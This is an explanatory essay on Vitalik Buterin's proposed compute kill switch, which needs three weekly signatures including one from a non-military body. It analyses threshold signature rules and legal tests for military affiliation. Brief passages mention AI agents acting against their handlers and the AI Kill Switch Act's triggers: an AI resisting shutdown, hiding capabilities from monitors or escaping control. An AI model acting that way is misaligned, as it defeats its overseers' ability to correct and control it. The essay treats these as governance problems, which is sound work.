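# Requiring a non-military key holder for AI compute: what it means and whether it can work

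## The three-signature proposal and its non-military clause

A non-military key holder is an organisation with no military ties that controls one of the cryptographic keys AI hardware would need to keep running. The idea comes from *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), a January 2025 essay by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum. Buterin suggested that large AI machines could carry a trusted chip that lets them keep running only if it receives three signatures every week from "major international bodies, including at least one non-military-affiliated". If any of the three bodies stopped signing, industrial AI computing would stop everywhere. Nobody has built such hardware, and Buterin did not define "non-military-affiliated". The term could exclude only armies and defence ministries, or it could exclude every body that takes defence money, employs former officers or answers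 to a government with an army.

The proposal belongs to compute governance, the attempt to control AI through the processing power ("compute") that developers need to train and run it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons for regulating hardware rather than data or algorithms. Large training runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, governments can restrict who buys advanced chips, and the number of arithmetic operations a chip performs can be measured and roughly indicates what the resulting AI can do.

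Buterin's essay sets out a philosophy he calls d/acc, which favours speeding up defensive technologies and spreading power widely over handing it to a central authority. Critics in AI safety had objected that this takes decades, while superintelligent AI might be about six years away. Buterin responded by proposing legal liability for those who use, deploy and develop AI, and said he would support the hardware switch if he became convinced that liability was too weak. He returned to the idea in December 2025 when, according to Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call To Pause AI* (2025), he answered Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a moratorium on data centres by recommending an emergency pause button instead. By November 2026, according to Frances's *Crypto Bubble Check* (2026), he also favoured slowing the construction of very large data centres.

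### How the weekly signatures would work

A digital signature is a number that proves who approved a message. The signer produces it with a private key, which they keep secret, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. The public key cannot be used to produce signatures, and a signature on one message fails the check on any other. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) applies this technique to AI chips, which can check whether an operating licence is genuine if they store the public key in memory nobody can alter. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building the public key into the circuit itself, which leaves no secret on the chip for a thief to extract.

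Buterin describes his scheme in a few sentences. Spelled out, it would run roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer fits each industrial AI machine with the trusted chip and stores in it the public keys of three bodies. Consumer hardware gets no such chip.
2. Every week, each of the three bodies uses its private key to sign a short message, in effect "AI hardware may run this week".
3. The owner of each machine collects the three signatures and passes them to the trusted chip.
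4. The chip checks each signature against the matching public key. If all three are genuine and current, the machine runs for another week. If one is missing, it stops.

The machine stops when its permission to run expires, so nobody sends a shutdown command. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) explains why an expiring permission is the only reliable remote off-switch. The owner controls what information reaches the machine and could block a message telling it to stop, but would gain nothing by blocking a permission. This has a large political consequence, because a key holder can halt compute by doing nothing, without anyone else's agreement.

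Most designs for such licences tie each one to a particular device. In Petrie's version, thousands of small security circuits on the chip each generate a random number for one-time use (a nonce), and the authority signs that number, so the licence works only on that circuit and only once. An authority issuing such licences can approve one owner's chips and refuse another's, which is often the purpose. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects remote enforcement to discourage smuggling, because the authority could switch off a diverted batch.

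Buterin wants to remove that discretion. The signatures would not be tied to any device, so a set that keeps one machine running would keep all of them running, and the three bodies would have no practical way to spare a favoured army's data centre while stopping everyone else's. This holds only if the signatures become public. Otherwise, the three bodies could together give a valid set to one operator in secret, and the operator would have every reason not to share it. As an optional safeguard, Buterin suggests that the chip could demand a zero-knowledge proof (a cryptographic proof that a statement is true which reveals nothing else) that the signatures appeared on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party can rewrite. This safeguard seems closer to a requirement if the aim is to prevent secret exemptions.

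Without the nonce, the chip would also need another way to reject old signatures. Each signed message would have to name its week, and the chip would have to track the date. Rejecting only signatures it had already used would not be enough, because an owner could leave a machine switched off for twenty weeks, save the twenty sets of signatures, and run on them for the first twenty weeks of a pause. A clock that the owner cannot set back would prevent this, but Buterin does not discuss one.

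### How large the pause is and how long it lasts

Buterin wants to be able to cut worldwide computing power by about 90 to 99 percent for one to two years, once there are warning signs that near-superintelligent AI is starting to do things that risk catastrophe. He calls this a soft pause. The switch is all-or-nothing, so every machine with a trusted chip would stop. The remaining 1 to 10 percent is computing power from machines without the chip, including consumer hardware. He deliberately leaves out laptops to avoid what he calls a "dystopian effort" to put kill switches in personal computers.

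A cut of that size leaves a tenth to a hundredth of the world's compute. Ansari cites an estimate that the compute used for frontier training runs has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a tenfold cut would undo about 20 months of growth if it fell evenly on the leading developers, and a hundredfold cut about 40 months. Buterin expects the extra time to be useful because people work differently in an emergency, and he thinks a year of "wartime mode" can be worth a century of complacency. He claims only that the cut would cause a delay, since he estimates that a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

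The mechanism doesn't set the length of a pause. A pause begins in the first week that a signature is missing and ends when all three are given again, so a pause of one to two years would take 52 to 104 consecutive weekly refusals. If only one key holder wanted the pause to continue, it would have to refuse every week while the world's AI industry waited for its signature.

### Why Buterin distrusts militaries

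Buterin gives two reasons, which support different parts of the design. One is that he thinks militaries are the actors most likely to be responsible for a catastrophe caused by superintelligent AI. He points to the past half-century of biosecurity, in which he sees militaries as willing to do frightening things and prone to mistakes, and to the fast growth of military AI in Ukraine and Gaza. This argument rests on the character of militaries, and it is thin as he presents it, because he lists no accidents and doesn't compare militaries with companies. More recent alarm has had another source. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* traces the fears of September 2026 to incidents in which AI agents acted in ways their human handlers had not intended, such as the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI then called for regulation to slow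 the training of new models. This doesn't refute a forecast about superintelligence, but if a company's AI could cause the disaster, a body with no military ties could still be the wrong holder, for instance because an AI company funds it.

His other reason is that he expects any safety regulation a government passes to exempt its own military by default, along with companies that cooperate closely with the military. He does not see liability as a solution, because he counts militaries among the actors who are above the law. He also thinks a legal order to shut down data centres would gradually move towards exemptions. His solution is signatures that work on every device, and the non-military clause is not part of that solution.

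The non-military clause becomes necessary once exemptions are impossible, because an army can then keep its own data centres running only by keeping everyone's running. If military bodies held all three keys and each wanted its own machines on, the pause would never begin, however alarming the evidence. At least one key holder must therefore lack that motive, and Buterin uses the absence of military affiliation as a proxy for lacking it.

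Coinlive reports that a user raised the opposite objection, calling a pause of this size naive without military enforcement. Buterin conceded that the task is daunting but replied that almost every proposal for dealing with strong AI is hard to some extent. The objection has some merit, because the clause settles only who may refuse to sign. States would still have to make manufacturers fit the chip and stop buyers from going elsewhere, and the institutions they usually rely on for enforcement include the ones Buterin distrusts.

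### How far the hardware is from existing

The technology is years away. Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale from deployable to speculative, and Buterin's scheme combines several of them. Off-switches built into chips and remote disablement both "require R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Cryptographic control shared among several parties gets the lowest rating, speculative. Ansari considers it for approving individual training runs, which is easier than supplying every machine on earth with signatures each week. Even so, he finds no prototype and no settled answer on how to manage the keys, choose the signatories, or handle one who does not respond. He reports an estimate that on-chip mechanisms in general would take leading chip firms 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that it would take another 4 years for enough machines to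 have them. Work that began in late 2026 would therefore reach enough machines between about 2032 and 2034.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) describe a quicker version. They think developers could add licensing to existing chips within a year by updating the chips' firmware, the built-in software that runs a device, but they rate its resistance to tampering as low. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think remote shutdown probably requires manufacturers to harden the chips during production. Resistance to tampering matters a good deal for a clause about militaries, since a military is the opponent most able to defeat weak protection. Ansari judges that even states could not profitably take apart thousands of chips one at a time, and sees a greater danger in a state planting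 a hidden flaw during design or manufacturing, which would then be in every chip of a production run.

Unlocked hardware also limits the size of the cut. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) start from a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and expect on the order of a million to remain unaccounted for after investigators have traced what they can. If a million chips escaped the switch and every other chip had it, the deepest possible cut would be about 95 percent before counting any consumer hardware, which is within Buterin's range but below the top of it. Koopmanschap and Barten also compare eight proposals for international AI agreements, of which four include kill switches and three include licensing through firmware. They leave the question of who would run such a regime to later research.

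### What one non-military key can do

Buterin's rule requires all three key holders to sign. It is a 3-of-3 case of a k-of-n threshold rule, which requires signatures from at least k of n key holders. Belfield describes a related arrangement, multiparty control over the start of training runs, as "akin to distributing a veto". Petrie and colleagues suggest that all, or a majority, of a chosen set of governments might sign operating licences. How much the non-military clause achieves depends heavily on k and n.

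Suppose that m of the n holders are military, and take the worst case, in which they act as a bloc.

The military holders can authorize compute by themselves if they can supply k signatures, that is, if m is at least k. To prevent this, m must be at most k − 1, so at least n − k + 1 of the holders must be non-military.

Suppose compute needs signatures from k of n key holders, and m of the holders are military. If all the military holders refuse to sign, n − m holders remain, and compute halts if that is fewer than k. To prevent the military holders from halting compute by themselves, at most n − k of the holders can be military.

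| Rule | Non-military holders needed so that militaries cannot authorize alone | Most military holders possible if militaries are not to halt alone |
|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 1 |
| 5-of-7 | 3 | 2 |

Under 3-of-3, a single non-military holder can stop compute that two military holders want running. Every holder has the same veto, so a military holder can also stop compute that everyone else wants running. Only a set with no military members would prevent that. This may be tolerable for Buterin's purpose, since he fears a pause that never starts. But a military with a hidden stock of unlocked chips could use a halt against its rivals by refusing to sign, which would stop their machines and its own declared ones while its hidden chips kept running. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out concealed sites with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s,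 a widely used Nvidia chip.

If two of the three signatures are enough, the clause as Buterin wrote it has no effect. It requires "at least one" non-military key holder, so the other two can be military, and those two can sign every week even if the third objects. If two holders are non-military, they can together authorize or halt the compute, and the military holder can do neither alone.

Under a 5-of-7 rule with three or four non-military holders, the military and non-military groups can each halt compute by refusing to sign, but neither can authorize it alone. The military loses its power to halt compute only if at least five holders are non-military. The rule also still works if two keys are lost, whereas under 3-of-3 the destruction of one key would stop the machines for good unless somebody could replace it.

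The arithmetic is based on the assumption that the military holders act as a bloc and the non-military holders decide independently, but the same pressure could make several holders yield together.

"Including at least one" could describe the set of key holders or each week's signatures. The two readings are equivalent under the 3-of-3 rule, because everyone must sign, but they differ under 2-of-3. If two holders are military and one is not, the chip could require that one of its two signatures come from the non-military holder. That holder could then halt compute alone by refusing to sign, as under 3-of-3. A single military holder could not, because the other two signatures would suffice, but both military holders together still could. This seems the better rule for someone with Buterin's worries, though he does not mention it.

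The non-military clause would constrain the cryptography. One way to build a threshold rule is to store every holder's public key on the chip and have the chip count valid signatures, which lets it identify who signed. Another is to split a single private key into shares, so that any k shareholders can jointly produce one ordinary signature. With the usual versions of that method, the chip can verify only that enough shareholders took part, not that one of them was a civilian.

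### What the wording leaves open

The effect of the clause depends mostly on the word "affiliated", and Buterin does not say what it covers. A civilian agency may employ retired generals or work with serving officers on loan from a government, and the person who physically guards the key might be a contractor who also works for a defence ministry. A university laboratory can be civilian in law and still depend on defence grants. Intelligence services are a harder case, since many are civilian bodies by statute and would be allowed under a literal reading.

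The most awkward problem is how to treat member states, because Buterin wants "major international bodies" as signatories and nearly every state that joins such a body keeps armed forces. If a member's army counted as an affiliation of the whole body, hardly any intergovernmental organisation could hold the non-military key, and the clause would favour private groups. If it did not count, a handful of governments could direct the body for military ends even though its charter gave it no military role.

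When Buterin complains about exemptions in the essay, he names both the military and companies that cooperate closely with it. He therefore probably meant "non-military" to require more than civilian legal status, but his complaint doesn't show how much cooperation would disqualify a key holder.

He also says nothing about the other two holders. The clause requires "at least one" non-military holder, so a military alliance such as NATO could hold a second key without breaching it. It is also unclear whether a national agency can count as an international body, which matters because many of the agencies with experience of guarding dangerous technology are national.

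Four bodies are useful for testing definitions of "non-military" because each appears civilian but is hard to classify for a different reason. Only the IAEA is clearly a major international body in Buterin's sense.

- The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites on behalf of its member states to check that nobody is diverting material to weapons.
- The US Department of Energy is a civilian department that funds scientific research and also looks after the country's nuclear warheads.
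- The China National Space Administration is the civilian agency that represents China's space programme in its dealings with other countries.
- The root-key volunteers are technical experts from several countries who help guard the cryptographic key at the top of the internet's system of domain names.

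## Judging a key holder by its legal status and mandate

The simplest way to decide whether a key holder is military is to read the law that created it. Under this status test, a key holder is military if that law places it in the armed forces or the defence ministry, or gives it a military mandate. Otherwise it counts as non-military, regardless of who funds it or what its staff did before.

The test is easy to apply. A Chinese official and an American official can read the same charter and reach the same answer without trusting each other's intelligence services or lists of suspect companies. Founding laws also change slowly and in public. An amendment to enlarge the IAEA's board, which the agency's members approved in 1999, still lacked the acceptances it needed 25 years later. This slowness is useful because designs such as Petrie's build the public key into the circuit, where nobody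 can replace it with another body's. The key holder has to remain suitable for the life of the chips, and one that qualifies when they are made should still qualify when they wear out.

A written mandate also makes it easier to refuse. If a defence minister presses a key holder to keep signing through an emergency, officials whose charter forbids military work can publicly give a legal reason for saying no. Without such a charter, even officials with no military connections have to rely on their own courage.

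However, a charter shows only what a government was willing to write down, and a government can use a peaceful agency for military ends without amending anything. The test can also give conflicting results. Lawmakers have separated military from civilian bodies both by who holds the office and by what the work is for, and the same body can be civilian by one criterion and military by the other.

### Civilian control of the atomic bomb

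After the Second World War, the US Congress had to decide whether the army should keep the atomic technology it had just built. The first proposal was the May-Johnson bill of October 1945, which grew out of a draft by the Interim Committee, a wartime group that advised on the bomb. Garisto (2021) writes in *December 1945* that the bill would have created a commission of military and civilian experts. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* adds that civilians would normally have filled the powerful posts of administrator and deputy administrator, but the president could have appointed military officers if he declared a security threat. Many of the scientists who had built the bomb campaigned against the bill, and President Truman withdrew his support.

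Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that December. Truman wrote to him that the new commission should be "composed exclusively of civilians", but that this should not disqualify former military personnel (Truman Library, 1946). General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, opposed McMahon's version. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* lists the small military presence and the plan to keep the weapons in civilian custody among his objections.

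McMahon won, and historians usually describe the result as civilian control. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (U.S. Congress, 1946) set up a five-member Atomic Energy Commission but did not expressly require the commissioners to be civilians. It required only the nine members of a scientific advisory committee to come "from civilian life". Older statutes kept serving officers off the commission, including one that barred officers on the army's active list from civil office. The Act suspended those statutes only for the head of the commission's Division of Military Application, who had to be a member of the armed forces. Anyone who applied the status test to the Act alone would therefore have missed the rule that excluded serving officers from the commission.

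The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* explains that "civilian control" meant a civilian agency would manage both the military and the peaceful sides of nuclear technology. The commission took ownership of all the country's atomic weapons and could make more, provided the president consented at least once a year. A Military Liaison Committee of army and navy representatives had a right to full information about military applications. If it objected to the commission's action or inaction, it could appeal to the secretaries of war and the navy, either of whom could take the matter to the president for a final decision.

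The Atomic Energy Commission passes the legal-status half of the test but fails the mandate half. It was outside the armed forces, but its founding law gave it the job of building nuclear bombs. If "non-military-affiliated" meant only "civilian", the Commission could have held the non-military key. Buterin almost certainly didn't want that, so a workable test has to cover an organisation's mandate as well as its legal status.

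### Waiting periods and their waivers

Truman's view that a former officer is a civilian did not satisfy Congress for long. In 1947, when Congress created the post that became secretary of defense, the House wanted to exclude anyone who had ever held a commission in the regular forces, while the Senate asked only for a civilian. They compromised on a ten-year cooling-off period. Congress recorded no reason for the compromise, but the Congressional Research Service's *The Position of Secretary of Defense* (2021) infers several from the debates. Members worried about civilian control while the country kept a large peacetime army, and about one service dominating the others. They may also have thought ten years was long enough for the wartime commanders' fame to fade.

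Congress later cut the period to seven years, then raised it to ten for officers who left active duty at or above the rank of brigadier general (or its naval equivalent). The current rule, in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces § 113*, applies the waiting period only to commissioned officers of the regular forces. A former sergeant or a reserve officer need not wait, though the secretary must still come from civilian life.

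Congress has waived the rule three times, for George Marshall in 1950, James Mattis in 2017 and Lloyd Austin in 2021. Each waiver requires a separate law, but both chambers passed Austin's on the same day. That law, *Public Law 117–1* (U.S. Congress, 2021), applied only to the first defense secretary appointed on or after January 20, 2021. Congress tightened the rule later that year. By September 2026, Hung Cao, the nominee for Navy secretary, also needed a waiver because he had been retired for five of the required seven years, according to Navy Times' *Cao needs special waiver from Congress to become Navy secretary* (2026).

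The Marshall waiver is the most worrying precedent for a key holder. Truman wanted Marshall to run the Defense Department during the Korean War because of his great national prestige, and Congress suspended a three-year-old rule to allow it. A decision on whether to halt the world's AI industry would also come in an emergency, with strong arguments for putting an experienced military figure in charge. A treaty would be harder to waive than a national statute because no single legislature could do it, but the treaty's members could still agree to a waiver together.

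Marshall's career also shows that a leader's military status is weak evidence of whether an institution is military. The army restored him to its active list in March 1949, with almost no duties and no place in the chain of command, and after leaving the State Department he served as president of the American Red Cross. Few people would call the Red Cross a military body because a five-star general led it. Conversely, the law requires the defense secretary to be a civilian but puts the secretary in charge of the armed forces. A cooling-off period could be a sensible extra condition for the people who approve a key holder's signatures, but it can't determine whether the key holder is military.

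### The rule for the top two intelligence posts

One American law is worded much like Buterin's clause. The director of national intelligence, who coordinates the US intelligence agencies, has a principal deputy. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense § 3026*, no more than one of the two may be a commissioned officer of the armed forces in active status, so when both posts are filled, at least one holder is not a serving officer. The rule dates from 2004, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed it in February 2026.

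The wording has a gap that a rule for AI keys would need to avoid. Allowing at most one officer across the two posts guarantees a civilian only while both posts are filled. If the director leaves and the principal deputy is a serving officer, the deputy exercises the director's powers, and the law is still satisfied even though no civilian holds either post. A cap on military key holders would leave the same gap under a 2-of-3 rule, unless the chip also required a non-military signature.

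The intelligence rule also guarantees the civilian less power than Buterin's clause would. A deputy lacks the veto that a 3-of-3 rule gives every key holder, so a civilian in that post may be unable to block an officer's decision.

The same section records Congress's view that one of the two should ordinarily be a serving officer or have a background in military intelligence, so Congress was not trying to keep military influence out. It did try to loosen a serving officer's ties to the armed forces. While the officer holds the post, neither the defense secretary nor anyone else in the Defense Department may supervise or control them, and rank alone gives them no authority over the department's personnel. The officer keeps the rank, though, and an officer on active duty keeps military pay, which the intelligence director's budget reimburses. Lawmakers evidently thought that limiting the number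 of serving officers was not enough and that the officer also had to be taken out of the Defense Department's chain of command. A test of a key holder's legal status would not do that on its own.

### Treaties that restrict the purpose of the work

Several treaties distinguish peaceful from military work by its purpose, largely regardless of who does it. They differ in what has to be peaceful.

The 1953 convention that founded CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, restricts the organisation's own activities. Under Article II, CERN does fundamental research, has "no concern with work for military requirements", and must publish its results or make them generally available. This is close to a model clause for a non-military key holder. It is short, applies to the whole organisation and rules out a military division. The duty to publish also gives outsiders a way to notice if the work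 changes. The clause doesn't restrict the member states, nearly all of which have armies, or exclude visiting physicists who once worked on weapons.

The IAEA's Statute, which came into force in 1957, gives the agency a peaceful mandate. Under Article II, the agency aims to spread the benefits of atomic energy for "peace, health and prosperity" and must ensure, so far as it is able, that nobody uses its assistance to further a military purpose. The agency's inspections follow from this duty, since a promise about the use of nuclear material is hard to rely on unless someone checks it. Another article forbids the director general and staff to take instructions from any authority outside the agency, but this formal guarantee of independence does not cover the governments that sit on the agency's board.

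The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 restricts what people may do in Antarctica. Article I reserves the continent for peaceful purposes and bans measures of a military nature, including bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests. It expressly allows military personnel and equipment to support scientific research or any other peaceful purpose, which matters because polar research depends heavily on military aircraft and ships. The treaty therefore lets an air force crew fly scientists to a research station, and it would ban a missile test there even if a civilian contractor carried it out.

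The Antarctic approach would suit a key holder's staff better than its governing mandate. A retired signals officer who maintains the secure room where a body keeps its key is doing nothing military. But a whole army command could also claim a peaceful purpose by promising to sign only for reasons of safety, which would defeat the non-military clause. Article I works because states can inspect one another's Antarctic stations for weapons, but nobody can inspect the purpose behind a signature. If a key holder refuses to sign, a refusal motivated by safety looks the same as one meant to harm a rival.

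The EU's AI Act goes further than any of these treaties in basing its military exemption only on use. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems on the market or in use exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities". The Act can therefore exempt a private company operating a targeting system for an army and still cover a defence ministry that uses AI to screen civilian job applicants. It also generally covers systems with both military and civilian uses.

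Article 2(3) is a reasonable way to regulate products, but no one can use it to decide who should hold a key. Buterin's signatures work on every machine, so there is no separate military use to exclude. His clause depends on the type of entity, which regulators must ignore under Article 2(3). The article is also a clear example of the exemption he expects governments to write for their own armed forces.

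A body whose founding rules bar it from helping militaries may have trouble signing a general permission to run AI hardware, because the same signature would keep military data centres on. If signing counted as assistance, the IAEA could never be sure that its signature would not help a military. A lawyer for CERN might raise a similar worry about its rule against work for military requirements. A general permission is probably too remote from any particular weapon to count as assistance, but the existing clauses were not written with such permissions in mind, so a key holder's charter should settle the point. It could forbid the body to sign or refuse in order to give any state a military advantage. This would restrict the body's reasons without making it responsible for everything people later do with the computers.

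### Civilian agencies with military work

The distinction between civilian and military is hardest to apply to dual-use civilian agencies, which are outside the armed forces but also do military work. Three US agencies show different versions of the problem.

The Department of Energy inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's weapons work in 1977. Its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) designs, builds and maintains the country's nuclear warheads, and the armed forces operate the missiles and bombers that carry them. The department would count as non-military if the test considered only its place outside the Defense Department, but not if the test also considered its mandate. Treating it as military is much easier to defend, because making warheads is its permanent duty under statute.

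NASA was designed to avoid this arrangement. The 1958 law that created NASA put aeronautics and space under a civilian agency, but gave the Defense Department the activities mainly associated with weapons, military operations or national defence. It also required the administrator to come from civilian life. NASA and the military share information and sometimes facilities, but judged by its founding law, NASA has a civilian mandate and passes the test.

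In August 2025 a presidential order listed NASA and the National Weather Service among agencies that have intelligence, investigative or national-security work as a primary function. This excluded them from the law that gives federal employees collective-bargaining rights. The order was part of a dispute about trade unions, and it neither gave NASA a weapons programme nor changed its founding law. But a rival government could quote it as an official American admission that NASA does security work, and that argument would have some merit under a loosely worded status test.

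The drafters of a key-holder rule could prevent this by naming the documents that count. If only the founding law counts, NASA passes, and a later executive order can't disqualify it. But a government could then add real military duties through orders and contracts without affecting the result. If every official document counts, those duties count too, but the test loses much of the stability that made it attractive, and a president could disqualify a national key holder overnight by signing a document about something else. A compromise would be to count later legal acts only if they assign military tasks, and to ignore mere labels.

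The Department of Homeland Security is a civilian department, but it contains the Coast Guard, which is by law a military service and a branch of the armed forces at all times. The Coast Guard moves to the Navy if the president directs it, or if Congress does so when declaring war. Read literally, the department passes the status half of the test, because its founding law does not place the department itself in the armed forces. It does worse on the mandate half, because that law, passed in 2002, lists defence readiness among the Coast Guard's missions.

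### The AI Kill Switch Act

A current bill would give Homeland Security the power to shut down AI systems. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) on July 23, 2026. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down.

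The bill would let the secretary of homeland security issue orders to companies after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include an AI system interfering with a lawful shutdown, hiding its capabilities from a monitor, or escaping its developer's control. They also include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. After consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, the secretary could order a response in proportion to the incident, up to full shutdown. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but a request for reconsideration would not suspend the order. A company that disobeyed could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

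The secretary would have to find an incident, choose a company and issue an order, whereas one of Buterin's key holders could stop everyone by withholding a weekly signature. The secretary's discretion would make the power easier to use in a small emergency, but also easier to use selectively.

The bill has no express military exemption, but its definitions come close to creating one. The bill covers a company only if it operates a sufficiently expensive AI system, offers it to others and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. An army that trained its own model and sold nothing would not be covered, although a large company that also supplied the army could be. The secretary would have to revise the definitions every year and consider whether to cover organisations whose work could advance AI for national security, so a later rule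 might reach further. As introduced, though, the bill leaves out the kind of data centre that worries Buterin most.

The bill also does not give the decision to a unit insulated from the rest of the Department of Homeland Security. It repeatedly gives powers to "the Secretary, acting through the Director", without defining the director. It would amend the part of the Homeland Security Act that governs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian agency that protects computer networks and infrastructure, so it presumably means CISA's director. The secretary who oversees CISA also oversees the Coast Guard, a military service. The defense secretary has no formal role in the decision, but the director of national intelligence does, and a serving military officer may lawfully hold that post.

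### Whether one unit of an agency could qualify

Neither CISA nor the Department of Energy's Office of Science, which funds basic research, has a military mandate. It seems wasteful to exclude such units because another part of the same department has armed cutters or warheads. The unit could instead hold the key itself, with no role for the department.

Where existing laws separate military and civilian work within one organisation, they usually wall off the military part. The Atomic Energy Commission had a Division of Military Application, and a U.S. Code note records that a 1967 amendment required the division's head to be a serving general or admiral. The NNSA is a separately organised agency within the Department of Energy. Its staff answer to its administrator and, through the administrator, to the energy secretary, but other department officials cannot direct them. These arrangements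 protect weapons work from interference by civilian colleagues, whereas a civilian key holder would need protection from interference by military ones.

Separating the Office of Science from the warhead program below the level of the energy secretary is also not enough, because the secretary is responsible for both. If the secretary can order the office to sign, or dismiss its director for refusing, then a person with a military mandate controls the non-military key, even if the office has its own premises and staff.

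A unit could plausibly qualify if a statute let it sign in its own name, barred anyone in the department from directing that decision, and protected its head from dismissal over it. The atomic energy commissioners under the 1946 Act are a partial model. They served fixed and eventually staggered terms, and the president could remove them for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The unit would also need money that the department could not withhold. With all these protections, it would be independent in nearly everything except its formal place in the department, and a legislature might find it simpler to create a new body. The status test can show whether such protections exist in law, but not whether a secretary respects them.

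Even a well-protected unit of a national government would have trouble meeting Buterin's other condition, that the signatories be major international bodies. It might be more useful holding one share of an international body's key, with several shareholders from different countries having to act together to use it.

### Results for the four test cases

The table applies both halves of the test to the four bodies introduced earlier. Here, a mandate counts as military if it requires the body to develop, supply or operate weapons or forces. A duty to inspect for weapons does not make a mandate military.

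| Body | In the armed forces or defence ministry? | Military mandate? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | No | No | Passes |
| US Department of Energy | No | Yes, nuclear warheads | Fails as a whole |
| China National Space Administration | No | None in its civilian role | Passes on paper |
| Root-key volunteers | No | None, but they have no founding law | Needs a different test |

The IAEA is the easiest case because its mandate is non-military, even though the subject of its inspections is military. It would still count as non-military if a state misused inspections to gather intelligence, because that would breach the mandate without changing it. The main legal obstacle is that the agency's Statute concerns atomic energy, so member states would probably have to amend it or make a new treaty before the agency could refuse to license AI chips. Either process would give governments with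 large armies a chance to renegotiate the independence that made the agency attractive.

The Department of Energy fails because of the NNSA, and its research offices could pass only with the protections described above. American negotiators might find this hard to accept when China's space agency passes, particularly since that agency works under a body that also supervises defence industry. The status test does not resolve that objection, but it does at least give the same result for both countries' space agencies, since NASA also passes on the basis of its founding law. A test that admitted one and excluded the other would need grounds that both governments could examine.

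A test of legal status and mandate doesn't suit the root-key volunteers because they are individuals. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain-name system, would pass because it is a non-profit corporation under Californian law with no military mandate, but that is little evidence of whether the people who help guard its key have military ties. A volunteer might work for a defence contractor or have left an army the previous month, and neither fact would be in ICANN's articles of incorporation. For individual key holders, the nearest legal model is the rule for defense secretaries, which bars serving officers and requires former ones to wait a fixed period.

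## Judging a key holder by its ties to a defence establishment

Under the ties test, a key holder is military-affiliated if it has listed links to a defence establishment, such as funding, joint research or an official designation, regardless of its charter. This would include a body that passes the status test but gets most of its money from a defence ministry.

The best argument for the ties test is that a defence ministry could use funding to pressure a key holder that refuses to sign. To sustain the pause Buterin wants, the key holder has to keep refusing for one to two years. Governments usually set budgets once a year, so a ministry that wanted its data centres back would have at least one chance to cut the key holder's funding before the pause ended, and could do so without giving an order or breaking a law. The key holder's directors would know this in advance and might keep signing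 for that reason alone.

Funders do apply this kind of pressure. The Alan Turing Institute is a charity that serves as Britain's national institute for data science and AI. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, told the institute in a letter that it should make defence and national security its priority, and that the government might review its long-term funding the following year. The status test would not have detected this pressure, because the institute's legal status did not change, and neither would a test that counted only defence money, because Kyle ran a civilian ministry.

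Defence money can also restrict civilian research. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes a March 2026 US Defense Department rule that bars defence funding for fundamental university research whose purpose is to work with certain listed entities, many of them Chinese companies, or to use their equipment. This condition would be awkward for a key holder that needed the trust of both the US and Chinese governments, even if nobody tried to influence what it signed.

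Ties also tend to leave records, such as grants and contracts, that outsiders can often look up, while they rarely learn about a minister's phone call. Deciding which ties should count is the hard part.

### The criteria in Section 1260H

Section 1260H of the US defence authorization law for 2021 contains the fullest legal list of ties to a defence establishment. It requires the defence secretary to publish, each year until the end of 2030, the names of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. Congress wrote it for a much narrower purpose than choosing trustworthy institutions. Circuit Judge Garcia (2026), in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, explains that a listed company cannot contract with the Defense Department or the Department of Homeland Security, or receive certain grants and loans from the Department of Energy.

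The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2025) reproduces the criteria as Congress first wrote them. A company could qualify because the People's Liberation Army (PLA), or another organisation under the Communist Party's Central Military Commission, owned or controlled it, or because it acted on their behalf. It could also qualify as a "military-civil fusion contributor to the Chinese defense industrial base". Civil-military fusion is China's policy of joining civilian and defence research and industry, and any of these made a company a contributor:

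- knowingly receiving government or party assistance through science and technology efforts begun under China's military-industrial planning apparatus
- affiliation with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, including research partnerships and projects
- help, instructions or policy advice from the agency that supervises China's defence industry, the State Administration for Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense (SASTIND)
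- official status as a "defense enterprise"
- location in a military-civil fusion enterprise zone, affiliation with one, or government assistance through one
- a military production licence
- advertising on a military procurement platform
- anything else the defense secretary considered appropriate

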